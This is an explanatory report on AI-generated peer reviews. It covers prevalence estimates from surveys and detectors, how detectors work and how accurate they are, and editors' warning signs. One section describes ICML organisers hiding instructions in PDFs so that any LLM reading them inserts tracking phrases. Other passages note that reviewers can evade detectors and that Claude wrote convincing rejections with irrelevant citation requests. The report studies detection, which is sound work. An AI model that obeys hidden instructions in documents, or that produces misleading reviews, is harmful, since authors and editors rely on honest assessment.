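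The reviewer's requests included forest plots and funnel plots, which researchers use in meta-analyses to display the pooled results of many studies. Baker's manuscript was a review paper, but it reviewed a policy and had no use for such plots. A chatbot may have applied a checklist for statistical reviews to it. A careless human could have done the same, and Baker allows that the reviewer may just have been incapable. Elsevier, which publishes *Heliyon*, promised to investigate and noted that it forbids reviewers to upload manuscripts to LLMs.

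*My paper was probably reviewed by AI* (Hong, 2025) describes a similar mismatch. Hong's paper tested a new method of environmental analysis in the field, and a reviewer faulted it for not examining animals' feeding and mating behaviour. The reviewer also complained that the paper did not fully explain the repeatability of its chemical analysis, although several sections covered this. Hong had an LLM write a sample review and found it strikingly similar to the reviewer's, but the journal's editor-in-chief thought it "highly unlikely" that the reviewer had used AI.

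Gans looks for three signs that AI wrote a review. One is pedantry about minor formatting. Another is contradiction, as when a reviewer complains that a paper lacks formal proofs and then comments in detail on the proofs in its appendix. The third is a request that doesn't fit the paper, such as asking for empirical confirmation of a purely theoretical one.

Even so, Gans had suspected only the most favourable of three reports on a single paper that were all flagged by detection software from Pangram Labs. In one report, the software flagged only the criticisms and not the opening description of the paper, so the reviewer may have delegated the part that required judgement. If the software was right about the two reports Gans hadn't suspected, an economist who knew what to look for had missed them; otherwise, it had mislabelled human work. Either way, the case shows how hard it is to recognise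 such reviews by reading them.

In November 2025, authors raised similar complaints about reviews for ICLR 2026. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) quotes Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who had received reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points". They also contained requests for statistical analyses that reviewers of machine-learning papers do not normally want. To prove that the reviews were AI-generated, Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan all the conference's papers and reviews. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, responded the next day, and the company screened them all. Pangram's labels are estimates, so a flag on Neubig's reviews would not have proved that AI wrote them.

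### Could the comment go in another paper's review?

One way to tell a generic comment from a specific one is to check whether it would fit in a review of a different paper. In an invented four-week study, 30 office workers get standing desks and 30 keep their ordinary desks. The standing group reports less back pain, and the authors credit the desks. The table shows two comments on this study and what happens if someone moves them to a review of a study about students' sleep.

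| Comment on the desk study | What the reviewer had to notice | In a review of the sleep study |
|---|---|---|
| "The sample of 60 is relatively small, which limits generalisability. The authors should add a power analysis and further robustness checks." | The number of participants | Fits as soon as the number is changed |
| "All the standing desks were on the third floor, where the company replaced the chairs in week two. Pain fell from week three. Could the new chairs explain the result?" | Where the desks were, what else changed there and when the pain fell | Makes no sense |

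The test works best if the editor first removes names and numbers that anyone could copy from the abstract. The figure of 60 makes the comment about sample size look tailored to the study, but the objection is the same without it. Removing the details from the comment about the chairs would leave no objection.

Lo Vecchio compared the two linguistics reports with a ChatGPT review of a paper on infectious disease. Both the reports and the review used phrases such as "enhance the credibility", and they shared two main criticisms, that the authors had not explained their methods clearly and had not covered enough of the literature. Baker's 14 statistical suggestions were even less specific to the paper under review, since they would have suited many other papers better.

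A generic comment can still be correct and important. "The study needs a control group" would fit thousands of reviews, but it is a serious criticism of a study that needs one and has none, so the editor has to check the manuscript before dismissing it. A specific comment doesn't prove that a human wrote it, because a capable LLM could notice a detail such as the new chairs and a less reliable one could invent it.

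### Generic comments from human reviewers

Human reviewers wrote generic and baffling comments long before chatbots existed. One reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article about Baker, who had more than 50 years of experience in scholarly publishing, recalled several nonsensical reviews, most of them from before AI. Another said they had received a review a dozen years earlier that was clearly about a different paper. These are only anecdotes, but they show why a senseless comment is weak evidence that AI wrote a review.

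*Beyond Imitation* found that human reviewers devoted a substantial share of their comments on strengths to general remarks about the manuscript, while LLMs tended to give more specific feedback. It suggests this may be because busy reviewers avoid checking every technical detail. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones, and the AI reviews did better on every measure they used.

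In Yang and colleagues' study, the human reviewers' questions were about six percentage points more likely than the model's to direct the authors towards a concrete improvement. They were also simpler and more often dealt with a single issue, whereas the model's were about 14 points more likely to connect several parts of the paper. Some of the "human" reviews may contain AI text, since ICLR reviewers were already using LLMs in 2024, so the study may understate the differences.

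## How many peer reviews are written by AI?

There is no figure for science as a whole, and the best counts each cover a single venue. The detection company Pangram labelled 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) estimates the share at 12% in a sample of 2025 reviews from the journal *Nature Communications*. Higher figures, including the claim that AI now does more than half of all reviews, usually measure something broader, such as how many reviewers use AI for any purpose.

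Researchers have three ways to measure AI use in peer reviews. They can ask reviewers whether they use AI, run an AI-text detector on each review, or estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying individual reviews.

### Asking reviewers

The most widely quoted survey comes from the publisher Frontiers, which questioned 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. The company's announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. This is the share of reviewers who use AI, not the share of reviews written by it. If 100 reviewers wrote one report each, and 53 used AI but only 12 of those had it write the whole report, a survey would give 53% even though only 12% of the reviews were AI-written. Frontiers does note that many reviewers use AI to draft reports or summarise findings, so some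 of the 53% use it for more than fixing grammar.

The result also depends on where the respondents work. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from the American standards body for libraries and publishers, breaks the survey down by region. In China, 77% of researchers used AI for peer review, compared with 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. A sample split equally between China and North America would give 54%, and one with three researchers from North America for every one from China would give 42.5%.

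Reports of the survey have garbled some of its numbers. NISO reports that only 24% of researchers had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use more than doubled in a year. But Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, a digest of *Nature*'s news story about the survey, says that nearly a quarter of respondents had increased their use over the past year. If NISO misread that figure, the survey has no 2024 baseline and so provides no evidence of a doubling. Frontiers also gives an "adoption" rate of 87% for early-career researchers, whereas NISO puts their use of AI in peer review at 61%. The higher number presumably covers AI use of any kind.

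Researchers in the physical sciences report less use. In a survey by IOP Publishing, about one in three used AI in some part of reviewing, most often to edit grammar and flow. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review*, an article on the results, contrasts this with 12% in a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley. It also reports that 53% use AI in more than one way, a figure easily confused with the Frontiers result. Since only a third of respondents used AI at all, this must mean 53% of the users, or roughly 18% of all respondents. IOP Publishing cautions against direct comparisons with its survey from the year before, because the newer sample was much smaller and drew on a different population.

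Surveys also rely on honesty, and reviewers who have broken a rule have a reason not to admit it. The ICML 2026 organisers ran an anonymous survey after the reviewing had finished. Dudík reports that 22.5% of reviewers under a complete ban admitted using an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted at least one use that the rules excluded. Only 1,311 reviewers took part, about 7% of the total, and the organisers left out anyone they had already caught. The most common uses were polishing the reviewer's own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%), neither of which makes a review AI-written.

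### Running a detector on every review

Detectors work without the reviewer's cooperation, and they count reviews instead of people. The ICLR 2026 figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published on Pangram's own website on 18 November 2025. The company's software classified each review as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. It classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and more than half as at least lightly AI-edited.

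As a check, Pangram ran the same software on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. Mislabelled human writing is therefore unlikely to make up much of the 21%, although Pangram was testing its own product.

The bigger difficulty is that detectors examine wording, so their label doesn't show whether the reviewer formed the opinions. A reviewer who reads a paper closely and has a chatbot write up their rough notes may get the same label as one who never opened the file. Dudík cites a test of five detectors on more than 50,000 reviews, in which the software often misclassified human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written.

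Emi argues that ICLR reviewers were letting AI judge papers as well as word the reviews, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, Emi reasons, the average scores would have been the same. But reviewers who rely on AI may also be more lenient or know less about the topic, in which case they would have given higher scores even without it.

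The random assignment in the ICML experiment avoids this problem. Pangram's software classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written when AI was banned and 35.4% when reviewers could use limited AI help. Yet the two groups gave the same papers almost identical scores, with an average difference of 0.002 on a six-point scale. The extra AI use under the looser policy evidently didn't make reviewers more generous. Much of it may have been polishing, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who have AI write the entire report.

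Percentages from the same company can also measure different things. For long documents, Pangram divides the text into windows and reports the share that contain AI text. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, found that 273 of 969 papers submitted to one of its 2026 tracks scored 100%. The organisers stressed that this score indicates substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that AI generated all of it.

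No equivalent count is known for ICLR 2027. The growing overlap Gusev found between reviews fits a rise in AI use, but it can't be converted into a percentage of AI-written reviews.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a collection of reviews was AI text without classifying any individual review, because they considered the detectors of the time too unstable.

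Their method treats the collection as a mixture in which a share α of the texts comes from AI and the remaining 1 − α from people. For each text *x*, *P*_human(*x*) is the probability that a human reviewer would produce it, and *P*_AI(*x*) is the probability that an LLM would. The best estimate is the value of α that maximises this sum over all the texts:

Σ log[(1 − α)*P*_human(*x*) + α*P*_AI(*x*)]

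The expression in square brackets is the probability of seeing text *x* if the AI share is α. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole collection, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The chosen α is therefore the share that makes the observed collection most likely.

A toy case with a single word shows how this works. Suppose the word "commendable" occurs in 1% of human reviews and 21% of AI reviews, and someone finds it in 5% of a large pile of unknown origin. With only one word to go on, the sum is largest when the predicted frequency equals the observed one:

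(1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.21 = 0.05

α = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.21 − 0.01) = 0.20

So AI wrote 20% of the reviews in the pile. In a pile of 1,000, the word would appear in 42 of the 200 reviews written by AI and eight of the 800 written by people, for a total of 50, or 5%. The 20% estimate would still be right, but the word would be a poor guide to any one review, since people wrote eight of the 50 reviews containing it and 158 of the AI reviews lack it.

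Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives instead of one word, and sentences instead of whole reviews. They measured the human frequencies in reviews from before ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies in reviews they had an LLM write about the same kind of papers, using the reviewers' instructions. A sentence in the real reviews for ICLR 2024 was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as before, and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". When the researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text with a known AI share, its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

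For four conferences held in 2023 and 2024, the estimated share of sentences in peer reviews that were substantially AI-modified ranged from 6.5% at CoRL, a robotics conference, to 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The estimate for ICLR was 10.6%, which could mean that AI wrote roughly one review in ten or roughly one sentence in ten of every review. The method can't distinguish between the two.

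The method also cannot show whose judgements the sentences express. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers had an LLM correct typos and grammar, but when they had one expand a reviewer's outline into full paragraphs, the method counted those as AI text. They explicitly do not claim that many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write entire reviews.

The estimate also goes out of date as people and models change how they write. If human reviewers in the toy case picked up "commendable" from chatbots and used it in 2% of their own reviews, the true AI share would be about 16%, not 20%. If newer models used it in only 11% of reviews, the true share would be 40%. Repeating the study now would require new samples from current models, but the last human reviews certain to be free of ChatGPT's influence date from 2022.

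### Different answers for the same conference

Several studies have estimated AI use in reviews for ICLR 2024. Shen and Wang classified 7.3% of a sample as AI-generated, and Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites a third study, which found that at least 15.8% of the reviews were LLM-assisted. The three results are compatible because a review can be AI-assisted without reading as if AI had generated it.

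The gap was much wider among ICML reviewers under the ban. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM reading them to insert two particular phrases into its output, and these phrases appeared in about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM. In a sample, Pangram's software classified about 48% of the reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed.

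Each figure is biased. The hidden phrases caught only people who uploaded the PDF and left both phrases in the review, so 1.5% is close to a minimum. The survey relied on reviewers admitting that they used AI. The 48% includes mixed texts, and even the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers that use an LLM, so some of those reviewers may have broken no rule. Among reviewers who had asked for the ban and got it, the software classified 41% of reviews as something other than human-written. Either many of them ignored a rule they had chosen, or the "mixed" label includes some fairly innocent editing.

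### Counts from journals

Confidentiality makes AI-written reviews harder to count at journals than at conferences. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* (2026) notes that nobody outside the editorial offices can study the reports of finance and accounting journals. Outside researchers have to study the few journals that publish their reports, or wait for editors to examine the unpublished ones.

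Shen and Wang studied reviews from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences. They trained a classifier on reviews from 2021, half of them real and half generated by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ran it on later years. It labelled none of 348 reviews from 2022 as AI-generated, one of 287 from 2023, eight of 460 from 2024 and 50 of 406 from 2025. The sharpest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024.

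The low numbers for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the classifier rarely mistakes human reviews for AI ones. They also agree with Liang and colleagues, who had found no significant increase in AI text at 15 journals in the *Nature* group after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 figure of 12.3% comes from only 406 reviews, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 16%. The classifier was also trained on AI reviews from only one model and one set of instructions, so it may miss reviews from other chatbots. Shen and Wang think their figures probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, since a report that a person wrote and an LLM polished could pass as human.

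The journal also publishes reports only for papers it accepts. If AI reviews are more favourable than human ones, as Emi found at ICLR, they may be over-represented among the published reports.

*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, could use its own files. In *More Versus Better*, an editorial by the journal's AI task force, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's software to analyse 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. In a follow-up essay, *More Versus Better, Part III*, the task force estimated that over 30% of reviews had some degree of AI involvement.

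That figure includes reviews that AI only partly shaped, so it is comparable to ICLR's "more than half", not to the 21%. The software scores each text from zero to one for how pervasive AI is in it. For submitted abstracts, the task force treated scores below 15% as little or no AI use and those above 70% as mainly AI-generated. Its own editorial, which AI had lightly copyedited, scored 8.8%. The sample excludes the 21% of reviews submitted as PDFs. Reviewers who use a chatbot may be less likely to upload a PDF, because they can paste its answer straight into the journal's web form. If so, the share for all reviews would be somewhat lower.

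The table lists the most recent counts. Only rows with the same definition can be compared, and even those counts may come from different software.

| Venue and field | Date of reviews | Reviews examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, machine learning | Autumn 2025 | 75,800 | Fully AI-generated | 21% |
| ICLR 2026, machine learning | Autumn 2025 | 75,800 | Any AI involvement | Over 50% |
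| ICML 2026, papers under the ban | Early 2026 | Part of a sample of 800 | AI-generated or mixed | 48% |
| ICML 2026, papers under the looser policy | Early 2026 | Part of a sample of 800 | AI-generated or mixed | 63% |
| *Nature Communications*, natural sciences | 2025 | 406 | AI-generated | 12% |
| *Organization Science*, management | Up to February 2026 | 10,389 since 2021 | Some AI involvement | Over 30% |

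### Does AI do more than half of all reviews?

On 7 September 2026, Science Media Centre Spain, which supplies journalists with expert comment on science, published an opinion piece by the geneticist Lluís Montoliu. The introduction to Montoliu (2026), in *Ciencia con IA*, states that AI systems, not people, now carry out more than half of the evaluations of papers. None of the counts above supports this claim.

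The introduction gives no source for the claim. Montoliu links to a *Nature* survey of about 1,600 researchers, but it dates from 2023 and covered AI's effects on science in general. The claim most likely comes from the Frontiers survey, which was of similar size and which *Nature* reported on under a headline about more than half of researchers using AI for peer review. If so, the introduction presents the share of researchers who use AI for peer review as if it were the share of reviews that AI carried out.

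The claim may also come from Pangram's finding that more than half of ICLR's reviews showed some AI involvement. That finding does concern reviews, but it covers only one machine-learning conference and includes reviews with light AI editing. The share Pangram found to be fully AI-generated was less than half as large. It would be accurate to say that more than half of surveyed reviewers use AI in some way.

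### From machine-learning conferences to journals

AI-written reviews are probably less common at journals than at ICLR or ICML. Machine-learning researchers took up LLMs early, and Liang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with them may explain why the language-processing conference had the highest share in 2023. Conferences also put reviewers under unusual pressure. ICML's submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each on a shared schedule. Many had to review because they had submitted papers. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews submitted within three days of a deadline. A journal reviewer usually handles one paper at a time and can decline the invitation.

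Journal Metrics, a website about medical publishing, takes the opposite view, arguing that reviewers at busy medical journals are just as short of time and have the same tools. It concedes that it is "genuinely uncertain" whether the conference rates apply to medicine. The argument explains why the practice could spread to medical journals, but Journal Metrics gives no count of how far it has spread. The American Association for Cancer Research has examined reviews at its own journals, mainly to see whether a ban worked.

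The *Nature Communications* data suggest that AI-written reviews are spreading at journals too, but later than at conferences. Shen and Wang's classifier flagged 7.3% of reviews for ICLR 2024, written in autumn 2023, and 20.0% for ICLR 2025, written in autumn 2024. At *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, so the journal seems to be about a year behind. Two years of growth at one journal is too little to predict where the share will level off.

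The emphasis of AI reviews may also vary between fields. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-generated reviews emphasized theory more and data less than human reviews did, whereas authors and editors elsewhere have complained of the opposite. The task force measured emphasis crudely, by counting words such as "mechanism" and "regression".

For a large scientific journal, 12% is therefore a better starting estimate than 21%. The 12% figure dates from 2025, so the share may well be higher now. There is hardly any evidence for small journals in law or history.

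These rates also allow a rough estimate of how often a paper receives two AI-written reviews. If 12.3% of a journal's reviews are AI-written and they are spread at random, about 1.5% of papers with two reviewers will receive two AI-written reviews. At ICLR, where papers typically get four reviews, a rate of 21% would mean that about one paper in five receives at least two. The true numbers could be higher, because AI use is probably more common in certain topics and regions. A journal that handles thousands of papers a year should therefore expect such pairs regularly.

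## How can an editor tell that a review was written by AI?

An editor can sometimes establish that a reviewer used an LLM, but the text alone rarely shows whether the LLM also judged the paper. The strongest evidence is a mark that someone hid in the manuscript before sending it out and that reappears in the review. A leftover chatbot phrase is almost as strong, followed by a positive result from one of the better AI-text detectors. Resemblance to a newly generated AI review, invented references and comments on things that aren't in the paper are weaker evidence. Two identical reports, as in the November case, don't prove AI use on their own, since people can also share a text.

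Experience does not help editors much. *Confidence without consensus?*, a paper on urology abstracts, summarises earlier tests in which medical experts tried to identify AI-written texts. In one test, experienced editorial board members did no better than chance. In a recent study of ear, nose and throat research, overall accuracy was 44.7%. These tests mostly used abstracts and essays, but there is little reason to expect better results with reviews.

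### Marks hidden in the manuscript

In March 2026, the organisers of ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers with a stake in them had used LLMs after agreeing not to. The organisers' statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), explains how they caught these reviewers. All of them were under ICML's complete ban on LLMs, and had either chosen it or said that both it and a looser rule were acceptable. ICML offered the ban partly to respect authors who did not want anyone to feed their papers to an LLM, according to its *LLM Policy*.

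For each paper, the organisers drew a different pair of phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, and their hidden instructions told LLMs to include both. The method comes from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

The dictionary yields more than 14 billion possible pairs, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. If a human-written review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, those phrases form 45 pairs, and the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is 45 in 14 billion, or about three in a billion. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews written under the ban. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was pointing it out.

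The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organisers deleted them all. For 51 reviewers, more than half of their reviews were flagged, and the organisers deleted their other reviews too and removed them from the reviewer pool. The organisers rejected 497 papers under another rule. Authors must nominate a "reciprocal" reviewer for every paper they submit to ICML, so that they contribute some of the reviewing they ask of others, and ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. The 497 papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers, who were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The first version of the statement wrongly connected the rejected papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

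In their statement, the organisers try to reassure reviewers who fear a false accusation by citing the error rate and the manual check, and they add that they did not use ordinary AI-text detectors. They concede that the penalties disrupted the conference. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, the committee had to replace the deleted reviews of other papers, and reviewers whose papers had been rejected might stop responding. The statement doesn't mention co-authors who had no part in the reviewing, though the rejections presumably hurt them too. Some of the reviewers wrote in to admit the violation.

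The organisers also acknowledge that reviewers could easily get around the method, which was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Even without evasion, an LLM may ignore the hidden instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. The 795 reviews are therefore probably the most careless cases. The phrases also do not show how much of a review the LLM wrote. Agarwal and colleagues say only that each reviewer used an LLM at some point, and they do not judge the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

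An editor has to plant such a mark before sending the manuscript to reviewers. If a suspicious report arrives for an unmarked manuscript, the editor has to look for evidence in the report itself.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

Some reviewers paste in a chatbot's answer without deleting the sentence that introduces it. DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (2025) reports that the ecologist Timothée Poisot received a review containing "Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure." A human reviewer would have no reason to write that to an author, so it is close to proof that the reviewer used an LLM.

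The leftover sentence suggests that a chatbot revised an existing draft, which is a narrower conclusion than DailyAI's claim that ChatGPT clearly generated the review. The reviewer may have written that draft after reading the paper or got it from the chatbot minutes earlier. Either way, the reviewer probably didn't reread the final version before submitting it.

### How a trained detector works

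Most reviews contain no such slip, so editors turn to detectors. Some of these measure how predictable a text is, using a quantity called perplexity:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to the *i*-th token, given the text before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1. LLMs favour probable tokens, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the review, but a human reviewer who writes in stock phrases can also produce it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both perplexity and its variation within a text.

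Pangram's detector is a neural network that the company trains on a very large set of human texts and AI-generated counterparts to them. It does not use perplexity. During training, software adjusts the network when it misclassifies a text. Developers then look for human texts that it still labels as AI and train it again on those, a step known as hard-negative mining. Pangram compares the task to identifying an author. Any writer makes thousands of small choices in a text, and a chatbot trained to give clear, helpful answers makes them in a characteristic way.

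The finished network gives each new text a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the text counts as AI-generated. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are human texts labelled as AI, but also lowers the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI texts it catches.

A network trained in this way learns patterns in the writing of particular models, which new models may not share. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but they detected only 26.6% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5. For Meta, they detected 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama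 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the new models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their companies' earlier models.

Adding the new models to the training didn't fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each LLM version, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught almost every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. (If each detector had wrongly flagged 1% of them independently, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.) A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

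### How accurate detectors are now

Detectors used to do much worse on peer reviews. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review*, gave 20 cancer-biology manuscripts from the journal *eLife* to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Claude wrote reviews and rebuttals, argued convincingly for rejection, and made plausible requests to cite papers, including some unrelated to the manuscript. GPTZero classified 82.8% of Claude's responses as human-written. ZeroGPT, a different detector, classified 60% as human-written, according to Briefly's *'A serious problem'*, a digest of *Nature*'s story on the study.

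Those numbers no longer describe the leading detectors. The most relevant recent test is in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), which used about 50,000 reviews of papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, and the researchers had several LLMs write others about the same papers. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram labelled none of the human reviews as AI, while GPTZero labelled 1%. The best of three freely available detectors caught only about 70% of the reviews written by newer models.

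The human reviews came from a public collection that the companies may have used in training, which would make the detectors look better than they are. But tests on other kinds of text give similar results. Epoch AI ran the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of human writing, a third of them scientific. Pangram and GPTZero mislabelled none, and Originality.ai mislabelled 19. Epoch AI also tested 297 passages that LLMs wrote from simple instructions, with no attempt at disguise. Pangram caught all of them and GPTZero all but two. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both also classified 200 human texts correctly. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on scientific papers from before LLMs, and it flagged none as AI-written.

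A detector that makes no errors on a few hundred texts may still make some on others. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 0.6% for 495 passages. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and it flagged one, a rate of 0.02%. The true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.11%, a tighter limit than the smaller test gives.

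In the same study, Pangram missed most of the human abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had reworded. This doesn't show that Pangram would miss a review that Muse-Glimmer had written from scratch, but it does show that a detector with a very low false-positive rate can still miss most of one kind of AI-written text. Results may also differ between versions of Pangram. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* discusses Pangram's claim that version 4 wrongly flags only one human text in 24,000, but Saha and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Nakajima and Mizuno all tested version 3.

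The choice of detector matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a small trial by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Pangram recognised all ten human-written articles as human, whereas ZeroGPT wrongly flagged some text in each as AI-written. An editor who uses the first free detector they find may get a nearly worthless result.

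Text length also affects how reliable a detector is. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* describes a test in which three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, so a single paragraph from a review is a poor basis for a verdict. Detectors can misclassify even passages of a few hundred words. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) describes running a 5,000-word essay through Pangram, which classified the whole essay as entirely human-written but a section of about 300 words from it as entirely AI-generated. DeBoer says no AI was involved. The reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection average about 350 words, and Pangram usually assesses a text of that length in one piece, so there are no other passages to offset a mistake.

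A second flagged review by the same person is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector may be repeatedly mistaking that person's natural style for an LLM's. Reviewers can also deliberately evade any detector. Epoch AI found that disguised AI text was hardest to detect in scientific writing, so a "human" result doesn't prove that the reviewer wrote the review without AI.

### How many flags are right?

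An editor looking at a flagged review needs to know what share of flagged reviews AI wrote. A detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written reviews it flags, doesn't give this number, because that share also depends on how common AI-written reviews are at the journal.

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common AI-written reviews are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, and a journal runs it on 1,000 reviews. If 20% of the reviews are AI-written, the detector flags 180 of those 200 and four of the 800 human reviews, so about 98% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags nine of the ten and about five of the 990 human reviews, so only about 65% of its flags are right.

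In general, if π is the share of AI-written reviews, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

Shen and Wang put the share of AI-generated reviews at *Nature Communications* at 12%. A journal with that share could expect about 96% of the same detector's flags to be right. Flags are less reliable in a field where hardly anyone uses LLMs to review, or when an editor checks every report without having noticed anything odd. A flag is more convincing if something else in the report has already raised suspicion, because the report was then more likely to be AI-generated to begin with.

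A lower false-positive rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, about 98% of flags would be right even if only 1% of reviews were AI-written. At their upper limit of 0.11%, about 89% would be right. So for reviews that people wrote without any AI, base rates are a strong objection to mediocre detectors but a much weaker one to the best. Even a low rate still produces false accusations when there are many reviews. Saha and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.1% would mean 75 false accusations among the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025.

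### Why a score can't separate polishing from delegation

Many reviews are partly human and partly AI-written, which these calculations don't account for, so Saha and colleagues also tested reviews that combined the two. They made some by telling an LLM to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of a human review without changing its content. They made others by giving it the paper and a list of a reviewer's main points to elaborate on, which made the text about four times as long. The table shows how often each detector gave the label "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", in the harder part of the test, which used a wider range of models and instructions.

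| How the review came about | Pangram: "AI" | GPTZero: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, no LLM | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human-written, LLM polished the wording | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human points, LLM elaborated on them | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Same, with extra advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |

The last three rows are nearly the same because the wording comes from the LLM in each case, and the wording doesn't reliably show who thought of the criticisms.

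Imagine 1,000 reviews. An LLM wrote 100 of them unaided and expanded another 100 from reviewers' notes. Reviewers wrote the other 800, using an LLM to polish 300 of them. At Pangram's rates, the software would flag about 200 reviews: 98 that the LLM wrote unaided, 93 that it expanded from notes, nine that it polished, and none of the rest. If the journal allows only polishing, 191 of those flags are correct. But if the editor wants to know which reviewers left the judging to AI, only 98 of the 200 are correct.

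Saha and colleagues conclude that journals can't currently enforce a rule that permits polishing but nothing more. They also think Pangram's figure of 21% for ICLR 2026 probably includes many reviews with substantial human input. The error rate for polished reviews averaged 3.1%, ranging from 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing to 5.5% when a model from Alibaba's Qwen family did.

Pangram and GPTZero apply the "mixed" label very differently. Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5% that way. A journal that bans LLMs completely would miss most polishing if it used Pangram, and a journal that allows polishing would gain little from GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts. Treating "mixed" as proof of AI use also leads to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram made far more errors on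 university application essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" counted as AI. GPTZero's error rate rose only a little, but it rose about tenfold when its less confident verdicts counted too.

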